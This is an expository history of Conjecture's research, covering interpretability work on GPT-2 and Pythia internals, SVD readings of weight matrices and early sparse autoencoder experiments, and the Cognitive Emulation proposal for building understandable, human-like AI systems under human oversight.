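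Winsor had suggested looking for alternatives to LayerNorm to make models easier to interpret. Removing it did help with one common method, which estimates how much a part of the model contributes directly to the final score of a word. With LayerNorm, removing one part changes the scaling of all the others, so two ways of calculating this contribution disagree. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that they agree once LayerNorm is gone. Removing LayerNorm did not improve a fast approximation for finding which activations matter, although the researchers had expected it to. The network still contains other nonlinear steps.

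### The statistics of weights and activations

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, published on 4 January 2023, plotted the numbers inside the GPT-2 models. Most interpretability researchers studied particular circuits, but the Conjecture team thought even crude facts about the whole model could rule out some theories of how it works.

The team found that most values in the residual stream followed a nearly Gaussian bell curve, roughly as expected when many small contributions add up. A few outliers lay far outside the curve, in the same coordinates from word to word and from block to block (a block is one attention step plus one MLP, a layer of ordinary neurons). The team suggested that these outliers might be a kind of scratch space, but setting them to zero made the model's predictions much worse, so they can't be useless. One commenter pointed out that earlier work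 on running models at lower numerical precision had already found such outliers, while the developers of GLM-130B, another large model, reported none.

The weights also looked Gaussian, but without the outliers. The team assumed that training starts from random Gaussian weights, so one explanation was that training had hardly changed them. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, the matrices that write to the residual stream grew from block to block, while those that read from it stayed about the same size. This growth was much weaker in the two larger models.

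Readers soon disputed the word "Gaussian", and one found that an exponential decay fitted some of the curves better. Conjecture's team accepted the correction in *Basic facts about language models during training*, published on 21 February 2023. The GPT-2 distributions lie between a Gaussian and a logistic curve, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. This also undermined the idea that training hardly moves the weights, because they start out Gaussian and must have changed to reach this shape.

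For this second study, the team used Pythia, a family of models of the kind the November overview had recommended. EleutherAI had trained the models on the same data in the same order, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The team examined 142 checkpoints for each of several models with up to about 1.4 billion parameters. The weights that compute attention became heavy-tailed about 20,000 steps into a training run of roughly 140,000. The MLP weights began to change within the first few thousand steps. The matrices that write attention's results back to the residual stream stayed mostly Gaussian throughout. None of the standard distributions the team tried fitted the final weights well.

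The outliers in the residual stream grew quickly early in training, then peaked and slowly shrank. They were small in the first two blocks, large through the middle of the network, and nearly gone at the end, where they could have distorted the prediction. The team thought such a regular pattern might mean the outliers have a function. It also suspected that they come from an interaction between LayerNorm and the training algorithm Adam, but it had tested neither idea.

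Almost all the patterns held across model sizes. Conjecture's *Addendum* also reported nearly the same patterns in Pythia models trained on data that still contained duplicate documents. To explain the distribution of the weights, the team proposed a model in which a signal passes through many layers of random Gaussian matrices. Some paths through the network skip most layers and others pass through many, and products of Gaussian numbers have heavier tails than the numbers themselves. The sum over all paths has a distribution much like that of the trained weights. If this were the cause, weights in later layers should be closer to Gaussian, because fewer layers follow them. That was roughly true of the matrices that write to the residual stream but not of those that read from it.

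In the comments on the second study, the team mentioned similar results on Conjecture's own models but said it couldn't discuss them in detail, which is consistent with the company's secrecy policy.

### Reading words from weight matrices

Beren Millidge and Sid Black tried to find out what a language model's weights mean without running the model. Activations depend on the input, and nobody can check every input, but the weights are fixed. Millidge and Black took the weight matrices apart with singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix M as a sum of simple parts:

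M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each v is an input direction, each u is the matching output direction, and the singular value s is the strength of the connection between them. The v directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u directions. To apply the matrix to an input, you measure how far the input extends along each v, multiply by s, and add that much of the matching u to the output.

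For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2). Its parts therefore lie along the two diagonals, with singular values 4 and 2. Here each part writes in the same direction it reads from, but the two directions generally differ.

Millidge and Black translated a direction into words using the model's last layer, which scores each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. A token scores highly if its vector points in a similar direction to the final residual stream. They replaced the residual stream with a singular vector and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

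In GPT-2 medium, this method gave readable lists for both MLP weight matrices and for the matrices that determine what an attention head passes from one word to another. One head in a late block had separate lists for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with words about fire at one end and ice at the other. The matrices that determine which words a head attends to gave no readable lists, perhaps because they deal more with grammar than with meaning. Random matrices gave none either, so the themes don't come from the vocabulary alone.

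Millidge and Black then labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the input matrix of each of the 24 MLPs. They counted a direction as readable if about 70 to 80 percent of its top words shared a theme. Most directions in the later blocks were readable, but most in the first five or so were not. The top tokens for the strongest direction in a matrix were usually very common or very rare. The next strongest directions were the most readable, and the weaker ones were less clear.

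To cover more models, Millidge and Black asked GPT-3 to name the theme of each list and used a second prompt to check its answer. GPT-3 found a theme for about 70 to 80 percent of the first 30 directions in each MLP of GPT-2 small, medium and large. The share rose from 40 or 50 percent in the early blocks to 80 or 90 percent in the late ones. However, GPT-3 tended to invent themes, and the second prompt only partly corrected this. Its labels also didn't show the decline among weaker directions seen in the hand labels, which they call a major inconsistency. They had no correct answers to check either set of labels against, so these percentages are rough.

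Because a readable list doesn't prove that the model uses a direction, Millidge and Black deleted directions one at a time by subtracting s·u·vᵀ from the matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", the word's probability fell much more when they deleted the fire direction than when they deleted others, and it rose when they deleted an ice direction. This is better evidence than the lists, but deleting one direction seldom changed the model's overall behaviour, because many blocks do similar work.

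Commenters objected that if two singular values are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane fits equally well, so the choice is arbitrary, and that nearly equal values make it unstable. Millidge and Black replied that the values were reasonably well spaced and that a misleading chart had hidden this. Another commenter noted that SVD also gives readable themes when applied to a simple table of which words occur in which documents, so the themes might reflect which words go together in text rather than steps in the model's processing. Millidge and Black conceded that the network might use mixtures of several singular vectors.

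One commenter asked how this fitted with the polytope lens, and the team said it didn't. The method assumes features are directions, and Millidge and Black took its success as fairly strong support for that view in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2. They argued that the residual stream carries information by addition, so directions should work better there than in image classifiers. The team said it wasn't committed to either view, but these results weakened the case for polytopes in language models.

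Conjecture also found readable directions in Pythia, although they were less clean than in GPT-2, formed only late in training and kept drifting in meaning. Davis Brown described similar results from VGG-16, an image classifier, where the strongest direction was again one of the less readable ones and tended to respond to fur or hair. The TransformerLens library includes the method as *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, with a warning that results can differ between devices and that the default settings don't reproduce the original results. More recently, *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLPs into singular directions and finds independent computations inside a single head. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies SVD to MLP weights as an alternative to training a separate network such as a sparse autoencoder.

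The choice to study only the strongest directions has held up less well. In its January study, Conjecture found that the singular values of GPT-2's weight matrices follow a power law and then drop sharply at the end. Independent random weights would give a different curve, so this was a sign of learned structure. The team thought the final drop probably meant that the model wasn't using some of its dimensions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) makes the same comparison with random matrices for BERT, Pythia and Llama models. Some types of matrix differ strongly from random ones while others stay close to their starting point, much as Conjecture had seen in Pythia. But the paper also finds that the smallest singular values depart from the random prediction, and that their directions overlap with important directions in the activations. A small singular value therefore doesn't prove that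 a dimension is unused, and a list of the top 30 or 50 directions can miss things the model has learned.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) returns at most 64 directions for each attention head in GPT-2 medium. Under superposition, there would be more features than directions, so even a complete list of directions would be too short, as with principal component analysis. When a commenter suggested sparse coding instead, the team replied that it was already working on this in a parallel project.

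## The December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders

The parallel project also searched for directions, but without SVD's limit on their number. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the first results in mid-December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from 512 known directions in only 256 dimensions, trained a very simple network on them, and recovered the directions almost exactly. The results on a real language model were much less clear, and a rough estimate of the cost made the team doubt that the method would ever work on the largest models.

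### A network that rebuilds activations

Sparse coding, which Black and colleagues had compared with clustering, relies on few features being present at once, as superposition does. Researchers had been developing algorithms for sparse coding since the 1990s. The problem is hard because an algorithm has to find both the dictionary and the coefficients, the weights of the dictionary's elements in each data point. Many of these algorithms search for the best coefficients separately for each data point, which is slow.

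A sparse autoencoder instead learns to calculate the coefficients in one step. It then uses them to rebuild the activation:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Dc

Here x is an activation with h numbers, and c is a list of J coefficients, one for each dictionary element. The columns of D are the dictionary elements, so Dc is their sum weighted by c. J can be larger than h, and the ReLU sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero.

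Training adjusts W, b and D to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1/h) · |x − Dc|² + (α/J) · (c₁ + c₂ + ... + c_J)

The squared difference between x and Dc is the reconstruction error. The sum of the coefficients is the L1 penalty, and α sets its weight. Every dictionary element has a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstructed activation, for example by making the elements ten times longer and the coefficients ten times smaller.

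Nothing in the formula refers to the true features. The three researchers, and a couple of others they talked to, thought such a network might well reconstruct the activations accurately using the wrong directions.

### What the penalty does

Three features in a plane show why the wrong directions are a danger and how the penalty can help. As in the earlier example of superposition, the true features are 120 degrees apart:

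(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

A rival dictionary has three elements that point exactly the opposite way, so that each lies halfway between two true features:

(1/2, √3/2), (1/2, −√3/2), (−1, 0)

Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The true dictionary rebuilds it as 2 times its first element. The rival dictionary rebuilds it as 2 times its first element plus 2 times its second, because the vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, but the coefficients sum to 2 for the true dictionary and 4 for the rival. The same holds for the other two features by symmetry. The penalty is therefore twice as large for the rival, and without it training would not favor the true dictionary.

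Counting the active elements would also favour the true dictionary, which would have one active element rather than two. But a count changes in jumps, so ordinary training has no slope to follow, whereas the sum of the coefficients changes smoothly. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) later avoided the penalty by proposing to fix the number of active elements directly, because balancing sparsity against reconstruction is difficult.

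The same example shows how the penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (1/2, √3/2), which is an element of the rival dictionary. The rival can therefore represent it with a total coefficient of 1, while the true dictionary needs 2. If every activation contains either one feature or such a pair, always at strength 1, the average penalty is the same for both dictionaries when half of the activations are pairs, and lower for the rival when more than half are.

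Trained autoencoders can also learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a test with two pairs of features, in which every activation contained one feature from each pair. The autoencoders mostly learned the four combinations. They often did so even when three quarters of the activations contained only one feature. The setup was very small, and the researchers expected the problem to be less severe with more features, because each combination would be rarer.

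There is a second cost, called shrinkage, which appears even when the dictionary is right. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and the autoencoder chooses its coefficient c to minimise

(c − 2)² + |c|

For positive c, the slope of this expression is 2(c − 2) + 1, which is zero at c = 1.5. The correct answer, 2, has no reconstruction error but a total loss of 2, while 1.5 has a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. So the autoencoder's estimate of the feature's strength is too low. If the penalty is λ|c|, a feature of strength a gets the coefficient a − λ/2, and any feature weaker than λ/2 (0.5 when λ = 1) gets zero.

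Sharkey wrote that he expected such undershooting and that others had told him privately they had observed it. A commenter on the December post then worked out the example with 2 and 1.5. Shrinkage changes the coefficients but needn't change the directions, so a test that checks only directions, as the December test did, can miss it.

### The artificial data

To make the test data, the team drew 512 random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space to serve as the ground-truth features. For each artificial activation, a random process picked which features were present, 5 on average, and gave each one a strength between 0 and 1. The activation was the sum of the picked vectors, each multiplied by its strength.

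In a real network, some features are presumably much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. The team tried to imitate both patterns. They drew a sample of 512 numbers from a normal distribution with random correlations and turned each number into a probability. They then made the probabilities fall exponentially along the list of features and rescaled them so that 5 features were present on average.

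One commenter objected that this correlates only the features' probabilities. Once those are known, the presence of one feature gives no information about the others. The team agreed, and said that features in language models almost certainly do occur together. The penalty is most likely to lead to the wrong dictionary when features often occur together, but in the artificial data, two features of average frequency appeared together in only about one activation in 10,000.

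The data was also easy because random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their typical overlap is about 1/√256, or 0.06, compared with 0.5 in the plane with three features. If you project an activation with five features onto the direction of an absent feature, the false reading is typically about 0.08, while a feature that is present has an average strength of 0.5. A small negative bias is enough to remove most of the interference.

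Several readers thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too few, since real networks probably have much stronger interference. The team agreed that this was a likely reason why the language model behaved differently. Another reader asked why the team hadn't let a small network learn its own overlapping directions, as Elhage and colleagues had done. They answered that random directions are spread out about equally well and don't require training another network, but the discussion left them less confident that the data was natural enough. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) criticised toy experiments in general for typically using fewer than ten features with unrealistic properties. Conjecture's data was better, with 512 features of unequal frequency, but still simple.

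### How well the autoencoder recovered the features

The team compared the learned dictionary with the true features using cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each true feature, they found the learned element with the highest similarity, and then they averaged these values over all G true features:

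MMCS = (1/G) · Σ over g of [max over j of cos(D_j, F_g)]

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. In the formula, F_g is a true feature and D_j is a learned element. The formula uses the learned element closest to each true feature because an autoencoder may learn the right features in any order. In the plane, the first true feature has similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and −1 with the three rival elements, so its best match is 0.5. The best match for each of the other two features is also 0.5, so the rival dictionary has an MMCS of 0.5.

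That value would mean something different in the larger test. Two evenly spaced sets of three directions in a plane always score at least 0.5 against each other, but a dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score only about 0.2. Useless extra elements and repeated copies of the same feature also don't affect the score. Because the score is an average, a middling value could mean that the autoencoder found all the features roughly, or that it found half of them exactly and missed the rest. Readers asked to see the individual similarities, and the team agreed that this would help.

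With a dictionary of 512 elements, the autoencoder recovered the features for values of α from about 0.03 to about 0.3. A weaker penalty left too many elements active, and a stronger one left too few. Conjecture also found that an autoencoder with too weak a penalty could have a low reconstruction error and still recover the features poorly, as one would expect from the rival dictionary.

The cost of shrinkage in this range was modest. For a single feature of strength a, minimising the team's loss gives the coefficient

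c = a − αh/(2J)

With h = 256 and J = 512, this is a − α/4, so the loss in strength is between about 0.008 and 0.075. The average strength was 0.5, so a feature of average strength lost between 1.5 and 15 percent of its strength.

The team was more surprised by the recovery than existing theory warranted. They cite a textbook proof by Wright and Ma that L1 minimisation can recover true features, and a 2022 result by Whittington and colleagues that autoencoders do so under certain constraints, including sparsity and non-negative coefficients. Neither result guaranteed that one linear layer, a ReLU and ordinary training would be enough to recover 512 overlapping directions. The report's main contribution was to show that they were enough. Other researchers repeated the result in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, published in June 2023, and released their code because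 Conjecture's was proprietary.

The team also tried autoencoders that learn to remove noise added to the activations. These also recovered the features, but slightly less well, and the noise level had to be set more precisely than the L1 penalty, so the team didn't add noise in the main experiments.

### Dictionary size and a badly scaled penalty

The dictionary did not have to be the right size, which was useful because the number of features in a real network is unknown. Dictionaries with 1 to 8 times as many elements as there were true features recovered almost all of those features, and the score fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. Researchers could therefore choose a dictionary that was too large, as long as they had enough computing power to train it.

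Larger dictionaries, however, seemed to need a stronger penalty. The settings at which the penalty became too strong formed a clean diagonal line on a chart of dictionary size against α. The team concluded that they had to search over both at once.

A reader found the line suspicious because adding useless elements to a dictionary shouldn't change how much dropping a useful one increases the loss. The reader asked whether the code divided the penalty by the number of elements. It did, but the formula in the post had left out the division. The team corrected the formula but defended the division because it kept the penalty steady as the dictionary grew.

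Shrinkage reduces strength by αh/(2J), so when the dictionary size J doubles, α must also double to keep the loss the same. The diagonal line therefore comes from the division, not the data. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, another post from June 2023, removed the division, which made the lines vertical, so the same α worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find than necessary.

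### Choosing settings without knowing the answer

Calculating MMCS requires the true features, which nobody has for a language model. The team therefore looked for other signs that α and the dictionary size were right. They used several, hoping that if a peculiarity of real data made one unreliable, the others would still be reliable.

One measure was the number of dead neurons, here meaning dictionary elements that never became active during a long final stretch of training. Once a ReLU outputs zero for every input, training no longer changes its weights, so the element stays dead. With the artificial data, dead elements almost never appeared in dictionaries of 512 or fewer elements. They appeared when the dictionary was larger than necessary or the penalty was too strong. The largest dictionary and strongest penalty that produced no dead elements fell within the range where recovery was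 best.

Another sign was what the team called loss stickiness. As α increased, the reconstruction error stayed almost flat for a while and then jumped. The L1 penalty also had a flat stretch before it dropped to zero, when no element was active. Recovery was good where the two flat stretches overlapped. To look at different dictionary sizes as well, the team put both losses on a common scale and added them, but the chart was hard to read. The team dropped this method in its next round of work, and one member called the way it combined the losses "pretty cursed".

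The most interesting sign was agreement between dictionaries. Two autoencoders that start from different random weights should agree only if both have found the true features, because there are many wrong dictionaries to learn and only one right one. The team calculated the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, treating the smaller dictionary as the true features. They expected that a dictionary that was too small would learn mixtures of features and so agree less, and that one that was too large would contain dead or repeated elements without a match.

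The report found that agreement between dictionaries was highest near the right settings, as expected. One reader disagreed, because the chart seemed to show the highest agreement for a dictionary half the true size. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, rather than mixing features, and that a larger dictionary then contains those too. If so, agreement is evidence that the features in a dictionary are real, but not that the dictionary is complete.

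### The language model

The team then trained autoencoders on the activations of MLP neurons in a language model of their own. The model had 31 million parameters, six layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons in each MLP, and was trained on text from Wikipedia. If the artificial data had been a good model of real activations, the charts for the three signs should have looked much the same as before.

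In the second layer, which the team considered roughly representative, even the largest dictionaries had no dead elements. The loss stickiness chart had no clear peaks. Dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features, although part of the chart comparing them showed a faint band of higher agreement.

The team listed many possible reasons. The dictionaries might have been too small or not fully trained. Real activations might contain noise, or a feature might be spread over a range of directions rather than having just one. The random directions in the artificial data had negative coordinates, whereas the outputs of MLP neurons are usually positive. The artificial data also had a low ratio of features to dimensions, and its features occurred together in unrealistic patterns.

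Tristan Hume commented that researchers at Anthropic had run into a similar problem while training autoencoders for sparse coding. Their loss curves had a clear bend at the right dictionary size on artificial data, but they had not yet found one on real data. This suggests that the mismatch wasn't just due to a mistake in Conjecture's code or a quirk of its small model, though both groups might have trained their autoencoders for too short a time.

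In another comment, a reader proposed running the method on data that clearly has few features, such as a dozen clouds of points, to see whether it would still report many. He also asked whether the losses were measured on the training data, and they were. An autoencoder with a huge dictionary can use spare elements to memorise noise, which the loss on training data wouldn't reveal.

### The estimate of the cost

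In the artificial data, dead elements appeared once the dictionary had more elements than there were features. The largest dictionaries for the language model had over 100,000 elements and none were dead, so the layer might represent an alarming number of features, more than 100,000. That would be about 400 for every dimension of the residual stream, or about 100 for every MLP neuron. The team noted that this was mathematically possible, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. They also noted that the model's vocabulary already contained about 50,000 tokens.

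Conjecture concluded that extracting features from the largest models might take more compute than training them. An autoencoder with 1,024 inputs and 100,000 elements has about 205 million weights, half in the encoder and half in the dictionary. The MLP it describes has about half a million, so the autoencoder is some 400 times as large. Six autoencoders, one per layer, would have about 1.2 billion weights, while the model they describe has 31 million parameters. If larger models had as many features per neuron, the factor of 400 would stay the same. For safety, one would also want to repeat the analysis often during a model's training.

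The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Autoencoders 40 times as large as the model would therefore take about as much compute to train as the model if they needed a fortieth of the text. The report gives no estimate of how much data they would need, but the team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little, which suggests they would need more compute.

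The figure of 100,000 was much less reliable than the calculations based on it. Surplus elements die only after enough training, so stopping too early leaves some of them alive. Dividing the penalty by the dictionary size made this worse, because going from 1,024 to 100,000 elements at the same α weakened the penalty on each coefficient almost a hundredfold. The team varied α, but the search was harder than it looked. In the model's first layer, dead elements appeared at a dictionary size of around 10,240, and the team thought this might mean that the larger dictionaries needed more training.

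The team called the evidence "very weak" and "tentative", and said they were not at all confident in the result. They still concluded from it that if sparse coding after training took too much compute for large models, the alternative was to build models without superposition, or with features that are easier to extract. Elhage and colleagues had already described this option, and the team found it increasingly attractive. They did not propose to give up sparse coding, because they thought it could probably identify the features of small models without a major effort, and that knowing how networks organise sparse features could help in designing models that don't need superposition.

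In a later comment on Conjecture's post, Sharkey wrote that many people had read too much into the number despite all the warnings, and that it would have been better to leave out the language model results, or at least that figure. He called those results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had been undertrained. He was reasonably happy with the post as a whole, and guessed that it had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months of work. He also took it as partial support for Conjecture's policy of publishing quick and rough results.

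### The April 2023 update

In January and February 2023, the team tried again with a much smaller language model, which had six layers like the earlier one. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of ten slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge that appeared on 30 April, also used different artificial data.

| | December 2022 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial features per dimension | 2 | 8 |
| How the frequency of artificial features falls | Exponentially | By a power law |
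| Width of the residual stream | 256 | 16 |
| Neurons in each MLP | 1,024 | 64 |
| Estimated features in one MLP layer | Over 100,000 | 512 to 1,024 |
| Estimated features per neuron | About 100 or more | 8 to 16 |

The charts for the artificial data and the language model now looked much more alike. The team suspected that severe undertraining had caused the earlier difference. That is plausible, because a smaller dictionary needs less data, but the new experiment can't confirm it. The team had made the artificial data more crowded, changed the frequencies of its features and shrunk the language model at the same time, and any of these changes might have brought the charts closer together. The June replication on a small transformer gave mixed evidence, because agreement between its dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that they might never have agreed completely.

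The team also listed 31 features at random and described each one after reading the text that activated it most strongly. Some were very specific, such as the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", the 9 in years that start with 19, Greek letters, and commas after numbers. Six were polysemantic or possibly so, and one might have been dead. Several others had labels that are hard to read as a single meaning, including one for "August", "March" and "section", and another for the word "rational" and the idea of a terrorist. From a labelled subset, the team estimated that roughly 600 features in the layer had a clear meaning.

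Six hundred readable features from 64 neurons would be a striking result, because no method limited to 64 directions could find that many. But Sharkey and colleagues judged the labels by eye and had not yet compared them with labels for single neurons or random directions, which they list among their next steps. A model with a 16-dimensional residual stream is also a very poor language model, and many of its features concern single tokens or punctuation, which are easy to label.

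The new estimate mattered more than the labels to the argument about compute. With 8 to 16 features per neuron, the first model's MLP layers would have had about 8,000 to 16,000 features each instead of more than 100,000, and the autoencoders could have been roughly a tenth of the size or less. Nobody knew whether the ratio would hold for larger models, which might represent more features per neuron because they have learned more. The slides also list this as an open question and include a proposal to measure how the number of features grows with the width of the layer. A commenter on the update doubted that anyone would ever have enough compute to use the method on the largest models, but thought it might not have to find every feature if it found the most important ones first. He added that it would probably find the most common ones first, because the loss rewards accurate reconstruction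 regardless of how much a feature affects the model's output.

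## Cognitive emulation: what Conjecture proposed and what it built

At the end of 2022, the sparse autoencoder team was increasingly attracted to the idea of designing networks that would be easy to understand from the start. Two months later, Conjecture proposed something similar for whole AI systems in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which LessWrong lists under the names of Leahy and Alfour.

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) means building an AI system from understandable parts, with the system solving problems roughly as a person would and staying within roughly human abilities. Conjecture wanted to be able to predict the limits of such a system, but did not claim that it would share human values or could be left unsupervised. The company planned to use these systems for research, including research on aligning far more capable AI, before anyone deployed the first AGI.

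Conjecture calls the proposal naive in its subtitle. The company takes no credit for the underlying ideas, and names Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought among those who had proposed something similar.

### The five elements

Conjecture uses "emulation" as computer scientists do. An emulator for an old games console reproduces the console's behavior on completely different hardware. Conjecture likewise wanted to reproduce human reasoning without simulating neurons. It could use a neural network or ordinary code, as long as the results matched what a human mind would logically do and nothing unexpected happened in the background. The company's model for this was the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. Programmers who need to switch off that protection must mark the code "unsafe", which shows readers where those errors could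 occur.

The second element concerns what Conjecture calls Magic, which is computation that works although nobody knows how. It includes most of modern machine learning and a lot of human intuition. Developers usually make AI more capable by adding Magic, in the form of larger networks and more computing power. Conjecture wanted to reduce it and to record where the rest was and why the system needed it. The company didn't expect to eliminate Magic completely.

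Less Magic should make it easier to predict and limit what a system can do. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add computing power, but they can't infer from this which abilities the model will gain. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Conjecture hoped that engineers who understood every part of a system could tell in advance what it would be unable to do. They would then notice before its abilities went from harmless to dangerous.

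Conjecture had the human range in mind. Laws and workplace rules are designed for people with roughly human abilities, and society has long experience with keeping such people reasonably safe. Conjecture argued that we know fairly well under which conditions human thinking works tolerably. It did not argue that humans are good by nature, or that they would stay safe if they could keep improving their own minds for thousands of years.

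The last element is that people can direct their effort at almost any goal. Speedrunners work hard to finish a video game a fraction of a second faster, and employees do many kinds of tasks for pay. Conjecture expected a human-like system to be similarly easy to redirect. It also expected that engineers could mostly leave out emotions, desires and values, because it thought these were largely separate from the ability to reason.

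This last expectation has the least support, and it fits badly with the argument about the human range. Conjecture notes that laws also rely on people's emotional and cultural limits and on their wish to preserve themselves. The threat of prison, for example, works because people fear it. A system that reasons like a person but fears nothing and cares about nobody would lack some of the restraints that make people manageable, so our experience with people would be a poorer guide to it.

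### Chess and the swap test

Conjecture summed up its aim as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." It acknowledged a drawback of this approach by comparing two chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second and evaluated them with rules that people had largely worked out. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced twenty years later, learned by playing against itself. Deep Blue took a great deal of custom human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero.

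Deep Blue wouldn't count as a CoEm either. Its engineers knew how it worked, but it played chess well by evaluating 200 million positions per second, which no human can do. A system can therefore contain little Magic without reasoning like a person, and Conjecture wanted systems that contained little Magic and also reasoned like people.

Conjecture proposed what it thought was a good test of whether a developer had built a real CoEm or just a slightly fancier unaligned AGI. In any system that involves people, it should be possible to replace them with CoEms without breaking the system or changing its behaviour much.

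The test is harder to pass than it sounds, because institutions often rely on people not all failing in the same way. Suppose a bank requires two clerks to approve every large payment, and each clerk misses one fraud in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both clerks miss only one fraud in ten thousand. Two copies of the same CoEm, each as careful as a clerk, would tend to make the same mistakes, so together they might still miss one in a hundred. The bank could then miss up to a hundred times as many frauds. To pass, CoEms would have to differ from each other as people do, or the bank would have to redesign its checks. Conjecture doesn't discuss such cases.

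### How it differs from similar ideas

Whole-brain emulation would scan a particular person's brain and simulate it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result an "em". Some people consider ems a relatively safe kind of AGI because they trust the copying process and expect an accurate copy to behave like the person. The em would still be a black box, since nobody understands how brains produce thoughts. Trust in a CoEm should instead come from understanding the finished system.

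In its earlier interpretability work, Conjecture tried to understand networks that had already been trained. For a CoEm, engineers would choose the parts and how they connect. The distinction is less sharp if some of the parts are neural networks. One reader of the proposal guessed that in practice it meant a lot of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining one subsystem of a language model after another until little Magic was left. Later statements don't support this guess. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) write that reverse-engineering everything in an already trained model seems hopeless. They mention internal tools that analyse attention patterns, but as an aid to debugging prompts.

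Ought argued for another related approach, which is to have a language model write out its reasoning and train it on the quality of each step instead of just the final answer. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. In a CoEm, separate components would carry out the steps and pass their results along, so the written procedure would be the one the system followed, at least down to the level of the components. If a component is itself a language model, the reasoning it writes out may still not be what produced its output.

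The proposal is closest to modular designs such as Eric Drexler's open agencies, in which separate AI systems propose, assess and carry out plans while people make the important decisions. Such a design limits what each system can do on its own. Conjecture added the requirement that the individual systems think like humans. A reader who noticed the similarity objected that dividing an AI into modules doesn't automatically make it understandable or easy to redirect, and that developers have to show that each particular architecture has these properties. This seems right, since a company's departments are also modules and outsiders often can't tell why the company does what it does.

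### Can anyone copy an intuition?

A reader who described himself as an average club player questioned the chess example. He said he plans a few moves ahead, but not much further than he did as a beginner, and he had heard that the same is true of grandmasters. He said his skill comes mostly from a feeling for which moves and positions are good, which he developed through puzzles and games and can't explain well enough to teach. It seemed to him that AlphaZero, with its trained network and its search, plays the way he does.

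If he is right, the more human-like of the two chess programs has more Magic. Two of Conjecture's elements would then conflict, because emulating a chess player would mean emulating the player's intuition, which Conjecture counts as Magic.

The best reply came almost two years later, when Leahy and Alfour wrote about proof techniques, the tricks that mathematicians use on hard problems and mostly teach each other in conversation. A few are now so well understood that they have encyclopedia articles. Leahy and Alfour say that a major milestone for CoEm would be to systematically turn such intuitions into reusable pieces of software. Experts would teach the system as they would a student, and would come to understand their own skill better in the process.

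This does happen with some skills. Chess teachers can explain why it helps to control the centre of the board, but students who know all the explanations still need thousands of games to become strong, which suggests that the explanations leave out much of the skill. Conjecture could also apply its rule for Magic that can't be removed by putting the intuition into a small network that only suggests moves for readable code to check. The engineers would then know where the Magic was, but they still couldn't calculate how good the suggestions would be. They could measure this in chess by playing games, but a comparable measurement for a skill like persuading people would be much harder and possibly dangerous.

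### Copies, speed and the human range

Several readers pointed out that software doesn't stay human-level just because it thinks like a human. A person can't make a thousand copies of himself or think a thousand times faster, but if a CoEm could do both, the copies would do a million years of human thinking in a year. One reader argued that a single system at human speed offers little that you couldn't get by hiring someone, while a thousand fast copies are a completely different AI system, which somebody would have to align as a whole.

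Even the limits of a single mind are uncertain. Another reader gave the example of arithmetic, which people did badly before they had positional numerals (in which the 3 in 30 means thirty) and surprisingly well afterwards, though their brains hadn't changed. A system that reasons exactly as humans do might find a similar method and exceed the abilities its engineers had predicted.

Conjecture gave a partial answer a few months later. In Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published in July, the company lists four things that its design avoids:

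- unlimited scaling of the underlying model
- autonomous agents and swarms of them
- big black boxes
- unsupervised training of a whole system from input to final behaviour

Conjecture's alternative was a library of small AI programs, each for one human-level task, and a larger system that could build new ones with a person involved. A thousand copies acting on their own would break these rules, so the dilemma describes a misuse of CoEm rather than the design itself. Conjecture says that such misuse would remain possible. It claimed that good design could shift the main danger from AI that pursues the wrong goals to people who misuse it.

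The rules also limit how useful the systems can be. If a person has to check the work, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the person can get through at most ten times as much work. This would be valuable in an ordinary business. But Conjecture hoped that CoEms would hugely speed up alignment research, and a thousandfold speed-up would require checking to take no more than a thousandth of the time, which nobody can manage with original research. So the more the company insisted on human oversight, the weaker its argument became that CoEms could solve the alignment problem in time.

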